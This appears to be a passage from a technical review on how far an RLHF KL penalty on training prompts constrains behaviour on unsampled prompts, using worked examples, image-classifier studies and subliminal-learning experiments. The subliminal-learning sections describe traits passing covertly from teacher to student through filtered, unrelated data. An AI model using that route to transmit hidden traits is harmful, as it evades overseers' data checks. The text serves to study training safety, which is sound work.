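For example, suppose a policy either agrees or disagrees with a user's claim. Each prompt has two numerical features, and the log-odds of agreeing (the *logit*) equal the first weight times the first feature plus the second weight times the second. The reference model has both weights at zero, so it agrees 50% of the time on every prompt. Half the training prompts have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), and a user sends a prompt with features (1, 1), which training never samples. This prompt combines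 two features that training covers well, and $C$ is 4, so an average KL of 0.01 nats on the training prompts limits the KL on this one to about 0.04 nats.

Theoretical work on reinforcement learning uses the same kind of ratio to compare two distributions of states and actions, with feature vectors in place of the gradients $g$. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the ratio's largest value the relative condition number and assumes that it is finite. According to *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization* (2022), this assumption is standard and shows why the training distribution should cover the feature space well. In a table, the special case where each entry has its own feature, the ratio is infinite for any entry that training leaves out.

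The condition is weaker than the coverage condition on prompts, which fails if users send even one prompt that training never draws. It requires only that the directions in weight space that matter for the new prompt also matter for the training prompts. But nobody can check it for all prompts in advance, and $C$ can be very large even when every feature appears in training.

### A worked example of amplification

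In the same model, the second feature now measures how hard the user presses for agreement. In 99% of the training prompts the user applies no pressure, so the features are (1, 0), and in 1% the pressure is mild (1, 1). Training changes the weights by (0.2, 1.0). A later user applies strong pressure (1, 5), which never occurs in training.

| Prompt | Share of training | Logit | Probability of agreeing | KL (nats) |
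|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure (1, 0) | 99% | 0.2 | 55.0% | 0.0050 |
| Mild pressure (1, 1) | 1% | 1.2 | 76.9% | 0.152 |
| Strong pressure (1, 5) | 0% | 5.2 | 99.5% | 0.659 |

The average KL over training prompts is about 0.00645 nats, so at $\beta=0.05$ the penalty for the whole change is 0.0003. On the unsampled prompt, the KL is about 0.66 nats, 102 times the average, and the policy has gone from agreeing half the time to almost always. The second weight has a large effect on this prompt but matters for only 1% of training prompts, so the average KL barely reflects it.

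Even a perfect optimiser can produce this change. At $\beta=0.05$, it is exactly the optimum if the reward for agreeing exceeds the reward for disagreeing by 0.01 without pressure and by 0.06 with mild pressure. The best logit on each training prompt is the difference in reward divided by $\beta$, which gives 0.2 and 1.2, and only the weights (0.2, 1.0) produce both. The objective determines these weights through the training prompts, and the response to strong pressure is extrapolated from them. Doubling $\beta$ halves every logit, but the policy still agrees 93% of the time under strong pressure.

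In the quadratic approximation, $C$ for the strong-pressure prompt is about 2,500. It would be 82 if half the training prompts contained mild pressure, and infinite if none did.

The quadratic estimate can look accurate on every training prompt and still fail on an unsampled one. On the training prompts it gives an average of 0.00675 nats, within 5% of the exact value. On the strong-pressure prompt it gives 3.38 nats, which is impossible because a two-way choice that starts at 50% cannot move by more than $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats.

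### Whether trained networks leave such room

A small KL limits the size of the weight change only in directions that affect the outputs. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) proves a version of this for single updates. If the KL is at most $K$ and the Fisher matrix is at least $\mu$ in every direction the update uses, the update's length is at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$. With $K=0.01$ nats, the limit is 0.14 when $\mu=1$ and 14 when $\mu=0.0001$. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says of this theory that the KL constraint limits the size of an update but not its location.

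Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to move weights in directions of low curvature, where they can move a long way with little increase in KL. Calculating curvature takes too much compute for long reasoning responses, so they used a proxy: the weights that matter most in a simplified reconstruction of each weight matrix. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights sharply reduces reasoning performance. Reinforcement learning changed them less often than expected by chance, while supervised fine-tuning preferentially changed them.

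Which weights changed also depended more on the starting model than on the training data. Five runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights. For one group of attention weights in a middle layer, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. When Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights of selected layers without changing the model's outputs, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

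This evidence supports two different expectations about unsampled prompts. If a direction has low curvature on all prompts, large movements along it are harmless everywhere, and the findings help explain why reinforcement learning often leaves old abilities intact. If the curvature is low only on the training prompts, movement along the direction can change outputs on other prompts, as with the second weight in the pressure example. The stand-in is computed from the weights alone, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them would require comparing the Fisher matrices of training prompts and unsampled ones.

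Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, made a comparison of this sort on small image classifiers, which served as controls for their quantum models. They trained each network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then continued training with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped and the digit labels still correct. They calculated what fraction of the part of the weight change responsible for the swap could be recovered from its effect on the digit outputs. The fraction was about 0.11 for a narrow fully connected network, smaller for wider ones, and close to zero for convolutional networks.

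A penalty on the digit outputs alone would therefore exert almost no pull against the swap in the convolutional networks. The swap came from training on clothing images, and training on digits alone probably would not have caused it, since the kernel is symmetric and carries the effects of reward and penalty alike. An unsampled prompt is most vulnerable to drift when the reward changes the model's output on it through one set of training prompts, while the penalty's pull comes mostly from another set. In the worked example, the first set is the rare mild-pressure prompts and the second is the common prompts without pressure.

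### The penalty's own effect on an unsampled prompt

In the quadratic approximation, the gradient of the penalty is $\beta F_D d$, and a small step with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $d$ with $d-\eta\beta F_D d$. The squared distance from the reference weights then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|d\|^2=-2\beta\,d^\top F_D\,d\;\le\;0$$

So the penalty alone never moves the weights further from the reference. It can still increase drift on a particular prompt $x$, because the KL on that prompt changes at the rate $-\beta\,d^\top F(x)F_D\,d$, which can be positive.

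Suppose the weights have changed by (1, 1) and the penalty covers only prompts with features (1, 0). The logit on those prompts is 1. The penalty pulls it to 0 by removing the change in the first weight, and it leaves the second weight alone. The distance from the reference weights falls from 1.41 to 1. The effect on other prompts varies:

| Unsampled prompt | Logit before | Logit after | KL before (nats) | KL after (nats) |
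|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 0.502 | 0.328 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | −2 | 0.111 | 0.328 |

On the prompt (1, −2), the first weight change added 1 to the logit and the second subtracted 2, so they partly cancelled. The penalty removed the first change, so the probability of agreeing fell from 27% to 12%, further from the reference model's 50%.

If a run starts at the reference weights and trains only on prompts with features (1, 0), the second weight never moves in this model, because every gradient from the reward or the penalty is a multiple of (1, 0). An unsampled row in the table stays fixed for the same reason: it gets no gradient. Starting at the reference weights therefore still protects a network with shared weights, but it protects directions in weight space rather than individual prompts. In the harmful case, the change in the second weight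 must come from another source, such as an earlier training stage, a second loss without a penalty, or rare prompts that contribute little to the average.

The penalty can raise the KL on an unsampled prompt even when the training prompts cover both features, if one feature is rare. Suppose 99% of training prompts have features (1, 0) and 1% have (0, 1), and the weights have again changed by (1, 1). Under the penalty alone, the first weight returns to its reference value 99 times as fast as the second. By the time the penalty has removed 99% of the change in the first weight, it has removed less than 5% of the change in the second. The logit on the unsampled prompt (1, −2) has then gone from −1 to about −1.9, and the KL on that prompt has risen from 0.111 to about 0.31 nats. If the penalty continued to act for long enough, the second weight would also return to its reference value, and the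 drift would vanish.

At the optimum of this two-weight model, the weights equal the differences in reward divided by $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ shrinks the drift on every prompt in proportion. The harm arises when training stops before reaching this optimum because the slow directions haven't settled, which is normal for rare prompts. The proportional shrinking also requires that the two weights can fit both kinds of training prompt exactly, whereas a real network must often compromise between prompts.

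Even the guarantee about distance can fail with other optimisers. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) notes that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, behaves early in training as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the training feature is (3, 1) and the weights have changed by (1, −2), so the training logit is 1. The penalty's gradient is positive for both weights, so a sign-based step of 0.1 lowers each by 0.1, and the total change becomes (0.9, −2.1). The training logit falls to 0.6, as intended, but the distance from the reference weights grows from 2.24 to 2.28.

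A penalty on the distance between the weights themselves would avoid these problems in the two-weight model, because it shrinks all weight changes at the same rate, including those that don't show up on any training prompt. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) study such a penalty for supervised fine-tuning in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. But a strong penalty on every direction also limits the changes that the new task needs, and they warn that too large a coefficient can reduce performance.

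### When the approximation holds

The arguments with fixed features hold only if the weight changes are small enough for outputs to change roughly linearly with the weights, and the gradients $g$ stay about the same during training. If both conditions are met, and the unsampled prompt depends on features that come up often in training, a small average KL is a good reason to expect little drift on that prompt.

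Malladi and colleagues tested these conditions on 14 language-understanding tasks by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, an early language model, on 16 or 64 examples per label. They counted outputs as close enough to linear if the straight-line approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and gradients as stable if the kernel changed by less than a set amount. Eight tasks met both conditions consistently. Several others failed, which they attribute to prompts that fitted the task badly, such as a bare colon for classifying questions, and so forced the model to change more. The kernel could solve one news-classification task, but fine-tuning with Adam still left the linear regime. They suggest the best run used too large a learning rate.

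Half of an improvement is a generous threshold, and the tests measured the task the model was learning. The pressure example shows that the straight-line picture can hold on the training prompts and still fail on an unsampled prompt. So the eight successes are weaker evidence about other prompts than about the tasks themselves.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bound the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. Without a penalty on weight distance, their bound on how far the weights move grows in proportion to training time. With the penalty, that bound levels off, but their bound on the gap in outputs keeps growing. Some features of the kernel may last longer than the full approximation. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence from language-model fine-tuning that the relative influence of one input on others stays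 roughly stable, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates the same pattern with handwritten digits. This stability helps to predict which prompts will move together, but how far they move still depends on the rest of the run.

Reinforcement learning can run for thousands of steps, long enough for the features themselves to change. The Fisher matrix at the reference weights then describes only the start of training. A direction that at first had no effect on the training prompts may come to affect them, which lets the penalty act on it. But an update that was harmless on an unsampled prompt under the original features can change the responses to that prompt under the new ones. Directions that the training gradients initially left at their reference values can also begin to move.

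## Does matching the reference on some inputs preserve behaviour on others?

*Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher model's output distribution on chosen inputs. The KL penalty is a form of distillation in which the reference model is the teacher, the policy is the student, and the inputs are the training prompts. The penalty can preserve behaviour on unsampled prompts only if matching the teacher on some inputs also keeps the student close to it on others. Researchers first tested this on image classifiers.

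### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, trained an image classifier on a new task without using any of the images it had originally learned from. They started with AlexNet, which had already been trained on ImageNet to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and added a second output layer for the new task. Before training, they ran every new-task image through the original network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the 1,000 old categories. They then trained the new output layer by itself, and finally all the weights together. In this last stage, the loss penalised both errors on the new task and departures from the recorded probabilities.

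The second term works like a KL penalty whose $D$ contains only new-task images. It uses forward rather than reverse KL, slightly flattens the probabilities, and sums over all the categories instead of sampling them. The new tasks included recognising everyday objects (PASCAL VOC), telling bird species apart, and reading handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives ImageNet accuracy after training on a new task, averaged over three runs. The untouched network's figure varies by 0.1 only because of rounding.

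| New task | Untouched network | Plain fine-tuning | Anchored network | Share of the loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC objects | 57.0% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 53% |
| Birds | 57.0% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 62% |
| MNIST digits | 57.1% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 28% |

The anchor reduced forgetting in every case but never removed it. Li and Hoiem attribute the differences to how similar the new images are to the old ones. VOC's categories overlap with ImageNet's, birds require finer detail, and handwritten digits give "poor indirect supervision for the old task". The anchored network still lost 0.8 points of accuracy with VOC, 2.3 with birds and 7.3 with digits, which fits this explanation. The anchor prevented a larger share of the loss with birds than with VOC, but plain fine-tuning on VOC lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, so an error of a few tenths would change VOC's share considerably. In a second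 network, which recognised types of scene, the anchor prevented 72% of the loss when the new task was indoor scenes and 55% when it was birds.

Li and Hoiem also trained networks on the old and new images and labels together. With birds as the new task, ImageNet accuracy was 55.3%, only 0.6 points above the anchored network, so most of the remaining loss probably came from competition between the tasks. With digits, it was 57.0%, which recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. The network could therefore have learned digits while losing almost no ImageNet accuracy, but matching its old outputs on digit images did not produce weights that worked well for both tasks.

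The share of the loss that the anchor prevents also depends on how much damage training does without it. When Li and Hoiem skipped the stage that trains only the new output layer, plain fine-tuning on birds cut ImageNet accuracy to 42.5%, while the anchored network kept 53.5%. Here the anchor prevented 76% of a much larger loss. RLHF doesn't add a new output layer to the policy, so the figures in the table are probably closer to what happens in RLHF.

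As an alternative, they penalised the distance between the new and old weights. Anchoring the outputs gave a better balance between old and new accuracy, perhaps because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in outputs. So a penalty on weight distance can work less well in a real network, even though it looked safer in the two-weight model.

Later work showed that the method's success depends heavily on details of the training. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (Oren and Wolf, 2021) applied it to sequences of up to 40 tasks, each sequence made by splitting up one collection of small photographs. On the 40-task sequence, a network similar to AlexNet lost an average of 50.5 percentage points on earlier tasks with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and 2.8 points without it. Simple random changes to the training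 images, such as flips and colour shifts, brought forgetting close to zero. But the tasks in each sequence had similar images because they came from the same collection. Oren and Wolf warn that when inputs are very different, matching old outputs no longer constrains the network on earlier tasks.

### Subliminal learning

Other experiments suggest that matching can affect behaviour on inputs that look unrelated. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data with no apparent connection to them. In one version, the teacher is a language model whose system prompt (its standing instructions) states that it loves owls. The teacher generates sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any response that contains anything else. A copy of the original model, without the system prompt, then trains on these numbers and becomes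 much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen2.5 7B model as a cat-loving teacher. A student with the same starting weights named the cat in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0% before training. In students of four other sizes from the same model family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) added identical random noise to the weights of teacher and student, which made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. Since noise has no meaning, this suggests that the trait passes largely through accidental connections in the shared weights.

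A policy and its reference model also normally start from the same weights. If the KL penalty works in the same way, keeping the policy close to the reference model on mathematics could help keep it close on medical advice.

### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the effect in its simplest case, and Zhang and Chen give the core of the argument. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step, with learning rate $\varepsilon$, on a loss $L$, for example one that falls as the model names owls more often. This changes the teacher's weights by $a=-\varepsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$.

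The student then takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs on some set of matching inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for those inputs. The teacher's outputs have changed by about $Ja$, so with a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the student's weights change by

$$s=\eta\,J^\top J\,a$$

It follows that

$$a\cdot s=\eta\,\|Ja\|^2\ge 0,\qquad \nabla L\cdot s=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\|Ja\|^2\le 0$$

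The student's step never points away from the teacher's, and to first order it never raises $L$. If the teacher's step changed any output on the matching inputs, the student's step lowers $L$, even when those inputs are unrelated to owls. If the student minimises a KL divergence instead, the Fisher matrix replaces $J^\top J$ and the argument still works. The theorem assumes identical starting weights, plain gradient descent, and a single small step by each model.

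For the KL penalty, the reference model is the teacher and the policy is a student that has already drifted from it by $d$. The penalty's step is $-\eta\beta F_D d$. Suppose a single small step on some loss $L$ caused the drift, so that $d=-\varepsilon\nabla L$. The penalty's step then changes $L$ by

$$\frac{\eta\beta}{\varepsilon}\,d^\top F_D\,d\;\ge\;0$$

The penalty therefore reverses some of the progress on $L$ or leaves it unchanged, even if $L$ concerns only unsampled prompts. For example, suppose the penalty covers only mathematics prompts, and one step on a second objective made the policy more willing to answer dangerous requests. If that step also changed the probabilities of any mathematics answers, the penalty reverses part of the increase in willingness, as measured by the second objective.

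The theorem is less reassuring for ordinary RLHF, where the reward on the training prompts causes the drift. Here $L$ is the negative of that reward, so the guarantee covers only the sampled prompts. A change on an unsampled prompt is a side effect of $d$, and the penalty may reduce it or increase it, as it did on the prompt (1, −2) in the two-weight example. The theorem also gives only the direction of the pull, not its size, which can be close to zero.

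### Learning digits from noise

Experiments with small image classifiers show how large the effect can become over a full training run. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats an experiment designed by Cloud and colleagues. Each network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on 50,000 digit images, with a loss on the ten digit outputs only. Its extra outputs also changed because they depend on the same earlier layers.

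The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs, not its digit outputs, on 60,000 images of random noise. Over 100 runs, it classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

In a similar experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, obtained 75.2% accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.5% with different ones. When they updated only the shared layers, accuracy was 73.1%. When they froze those layers and updated only the weights of the extra outputs, accuracy stayed at 8.4%, the same as with no training.

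So matching a teacher on one kind of input can bring a student much closer to it on another. But in these experiments the student was trained only to match the teacher, so no other objective opposed the transfer. In RLHF, optimizing the reward changes the same weights that the penalty acts to restore.

Kitkana and Arora also trained the student to match the teacher's extra outputs on noise while an opposing KL penalty held those same outputs close to the student's starting model. The penalty kept its full strength for the first of five passes through the data, then faded steadily to zero. The student still reached 49.0% on real digits, not far below the 55.3% it reached without the penalty. The penalty slowed the student at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. A constant penalty might have had more effect. Kitkana and Arora note that Yanagisawa and colleagues (2025) had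 reported success with a fading penalty in small language models.

### Many steps and large drift

The theorem covers only the student's first step. To see what happens later, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the teacher on noise with the gradient for improving digit classification throughout training. The two gradients pointed in compatible directions at 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so they were almost unrelated on a typical step.

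This slight bias was enough to produce the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora removed from each update the component that would have improved digit classification, accuracy fell from more than 50% to 10.1%, which is no better than chance, but the student still matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well. Close agreement on some inputs therefore doesn't determine behaviour on others. In the ordinary runs, the transfer came from the path that gradient descent happened to take.

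Li and colleagues extend the theory to many steps by splitting the student's update into three parts. The first keeps the favourable sign from the theorem. The second comes from changes in the gradients during training, and the third from the teacher's updates on other examples. Li and colleagues assume that the last two are noise that averages out, which fits the weak but persistent alignment that Kitkana and Arora measured. Because this is an assumption, the theorem still gives no guarantee for a whole run.

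The size of the teacher's drift matters too. Zhang and Chen varied how far the teacher moved from the shared starting weights by changing its learning rate. As the distance grew, the student's accuracy first rose, because the teacher had learned more, and then fell. After a large move, the linear approximation around the starting weights is no longer accurate, and many different weight changes can produce similar outputs on the matching inputs. By the same reasoning, a KL penalty should reverse small drift on other prompts more reliably than large drift.

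### Which inputs spread the effect furthest

A narrow set of training prompts is more like Zhang and Chen's trouser-and-sandal experiment. The network that had learned the swapped labels also served as a teacher. The student started with the weights the teacher had before learning the swap, and was trained to match the teacher's digit outputs on ordinary digit images. In a narrow fully connected network, the student made the swap about 41% as often as the teacher, with a standard error of 16 points. The swap transferred less in wider networks and almost not at all in convolutional ones. This agrees with the earlier measurement that little of the relevant weight change was visible in the digit outputs.

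Li and colleagues compared different inputs for matching. In the digit experiment, random noise transferred more digit-recognition skill than real digit images did. Images with a single constant value or shuffled pixels did worse than real digits or failed completely. They argue that noise activates a wider range of the network's internal features.

Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern with a teacher biased towards cats. Students trained on the teacher's responses to number prompts named the cat in 90.8% of answers, compared with 63.1% for random gibberish, 34.3% for medical questions, and 3.2% without the teacher's bias. This comparison is less clear because medical questions leave the teacher less freedom in its answers, so the medical data may have contained less trace of the bias.

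These results complicate Li and Hoiem's explanation, since random noise doesn't resemble digits. Matching may preserve a behaviour only if the model's outputs on the matched inputs depend on the same weights as that behaviour. This can happen because the matched inputs resemble the inputs for that behaviour or because they are very varied. MNIST digits are a poor choice for preserving behaviour on ImageNet because they look nothing like photographs and are much alike. This suggests that the subject matter of the training prompts doesn't reliably predict which other behaviours the KL penalty protects.

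### Limits in language models

In language models, the effect is much more fragile. Most experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. When Blank and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, students acquired the teacher's preference only with LoRA. When training updated all the weights, the preference never rose above its original level.

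*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) also found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the effect grew and then shrank as the rank increased. In Qwen2.5-7B, 9.5% of answers mentioned cats before training, compared with 39.0% after training at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128. The effect for eagles peaked at rank 128, where 71.9% of answers mentioned them.

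The two groups disagree about the optimiser. Blank and colleagues report that the effect required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent did not produce the effect even when it reached a similar training loss. They attribute this to a small number of weights with very large gradients, which drown out the weak signal from the teacher's trait. Nief and colleagues found similar transfer with both plain gradient descent and AdamW, a close relative of Adam, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. If an adaptive optimiser is necessary, the one-step theorem cannot fully explain the effect in language models, because it assumes plain gradient descent. Neither requirement applies to the digit classifiers, where Blank and colleagues obtained the effect with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent.

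Some kinds of transfer still occur in language models under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also built teachers by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, such as one that made it talk like a pirate. Students that trained all their weights on number sequences from these teachers shifted toward the teacher's style, though less than students trained with LoRA.

The effect can also depend on the exact wording around the prompt. Nief and colleagues' students trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by stating that the model is Qwen. In the eagle experiment at rank 128, 71.9% of answers mentioned eagles with that system prompt and 7.9% without it. For cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA matrices only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. If the KL penalty's influence depends on the system prompt in the same way, it could preserve behaviour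 under the one used in training but not under another.

Results differ between studies even for the same model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer, whereas Hadley and Gultepe raised the preference for the target animal to nearly 100%.

In one respect, matching the teacher was harder in these experiments than it is under a KL penalty. The students learned from text that the teacher had generated, which provides less information than the penalty's comparison of the two models' probabilities for every token. A student that learns no preference from number sequences is therefore weak evidence that a KL penalty has no effect on unsampled prompts.

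*Learning without Forgetting* gives a better idea of how large the effect might be, because its anchor had to compete with a new task throughout training. With AlexNet and the initial stage for the new output layer, the anchor prevented between 28% and 72% of the loss in accuracy. It prevented the least when the new images had little in common with the old ones. A KL penalty therefore probably gives partial protection on unsampled prompts that rely on the same weights as the training prompts, but the evidence does not justify assuming that any particular unsampled prompt is safe. The evidence also comes mostly from image classifiers and animal preferences, so measurements of forgetting in language models are a more direct test.

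## Does the KL on training prompts predict what changes elsewhere?

Developers can measure the KL on their training prompts, but not on every prompt that users might send. If the KL on training prompts predicted changes elsewhere, it would be a useful warning sign, even though the objective doesn't limit changes on unsampled prompts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report that the higher a model's KL on a new task's prompts, the more ability it lost on other tasks.

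This result could support three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next: that the KL correlates with average forgetting, that lowering the KL reduces forgetting, and that the KL bounds the drift on every prompt.

### The experiments in RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. On each task they compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

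For the language model, they measured forgetting on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HumanEval (programming). They tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. As the new skill improved, scores on these earlier tasks stayed almost constant under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most steeply after training on mathematics.

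The reinforcement learning runs in these experiments had no KL penalty, so whatever kept the policy close to its starting point came from the training method itself. The comparison therefore shows what the KL predicts, but not what adding a penalty would do.

Training language models hundreds of times costs too much, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference in a small image classifier. They first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, where it only had to get odd or even right, so any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Each method had about 500 runs, including checkpoints from partway through training.

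When they plotted forgetting against the KL on the digit images, the runs from both methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting between runs. They repeated the fit with other measures of change:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
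| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-distance measure (L2) between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by the old task's Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Largest stretch in any direction (spectral norm) of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations (L1 and L2) | 0.52 and 0.55 |

Forward KL was the best predictor, but RLHF penalises reverse KL. The difference between 0.96 and 0.93 is small here, but the two measures can differ greatly when a policy stops giving some of the reference model's responses.

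The weak result for the Fisher-weighted distance is more surprising. For small weight changes, a distance weighted by the old task's Fisher matrix approximates the KL on the old task, so it ought to predict forgetting better than any measurement on the new task. The weights may have moved too far for that approximation to hold.

In the language models, the same kind of fit had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Lambert quotes an $R^2$ of 0.96 in his textbook without mentioning that it comes from the image classifier, so readers may expect a closer fit in language models than the experiments found.

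These results are good evidence for the first claim, at least among runs that share a starting model and a task. Shenfeld and colleagues write that they "lack a mechanistic account" of why larger shifts on the new task disrupt earlier knowledge. They did find that single training steps with a larger change in KL tended to point more in the direction that raised the loss on clothing. The effect therefore appears in individual updates, but this does not explain why steps with a larger change in KL tend to point that way.

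### Whether a smaller KL causes less forgetting

A third factor, such as the learning rate, could produce a correlation across runs by raising both the KL and forgetting. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the KL directly by choosing different labels for supervised training.

The parity task allows many perfect solutions at different distances from the starting network. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 18% and the odd digits 10% between them. Any distribution over even digits is perfectly accurate:

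| Labels used for the picture | Reverse KL from the starting network (nats) |
|---|---|
| Each even digit 20% of the time | 0.11 |
| 0 or 4, half the time each | 1.02 |
| Always 0 | 1.71 |

The first row keeps the starting network's preferences among the correct answers and removes only the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the nearest perfect distribution for every image and trained a classifier on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" classifier forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, while a classifier fine-tuned on arbitrary labels forgot more. In another test, a classifier trained to imitate a reinforcement-learning model's outputs matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depended more on the outputs the network learned than on the algorithm that trained it.

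The oracle experiment is the best evidence for the second claim because it changes the target but keeps the method the same. But choosing nearer labels also reduces other things, including the size of the errors that drive each update, so the experiment does not show that KL is the cause. The experiment also selects the nearest of many equally good solutions, whereas a policy trained with a KL penalty may end up close to the reference model because it has learned less.

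The experiment also does not show how a penalty behaves in a large model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found that removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most of their settings. The second claim is therefore well supported for the choice between solutions in one small network, but much less certain for the coefficient $\beta$ in RLHF.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

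Reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning the model trains on responses it has just generated. It therefore reinforces answers it already gives with reasonable probability. Supervised fine-tuning can instead pull the model toward answers it would almost never give. In the mathematics experiment, for example, Qwen imitated solutions written by another model, DeepSeek R1.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning by pushing probability away from wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers stayed about as close to the starting model as GRPO did, while a method that learned from wrong answers but used fixed data behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training on on-policy data was therefore what kept the model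 close to its starting point.

They also prove a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose the policy samples many responses and discards the failures. The remaining responses follow the distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the current policy among all those that always succeed, as in the first row of the digit example. A policy-gradient update moves the model toward that distribution, as far as the model can represent it. If each update is carried through to the best fit, repeating the two steps leads to

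$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $P^*$ is the set of policies that always succeed, and $\Pi$ is the set that the model can represent. Reinforcement learning then finds the nearest perfect policy without any KL penalty.

The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ is convex. In the detailed proof, this means that averaging the log-probabilities of any two policies in the set, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one, gives another policy in the set. The earlier two-weight model has this property because its logits are linear in the weights. Neural networks in general do not have it, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, so training may settle on a perfect policy that is not the nearest one.

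A more basic limit is that the theorem concerns a single distribution over responses, so it does not cover unsampled prompts. Even if training found exactly the nearest solution on the new task, different weights could produce the same outputs on that task but different outputs on other prompts. The theorem therefore helps explain why the KL on the training prompts stays small, but not why a small KL there should go with little forgetting elsewhere.

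Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a simulation with bell curves. One peak of the distribution stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model has both peaks, minimising reverse KL, as reinforcement learning does, moves the new peak toward its target and leaves the old one nearly intact. Minimising forward KL, as supervised fine-tuning does, takes probability from the old peak. By the time the new task was 90% learned, the overlap with old knowledge had fallen by 0.12. When the target was further away, reinforcement learning forgot too. But both peaks belong to one distribution, so the simulation, like the theorem, leaves out the shared weights that connect different prompts.

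### Replications and contrary results

Chen and colleagues replicated the main comparison with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when models were trained on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game called Countdown. In one extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on a benchmark of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised training on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

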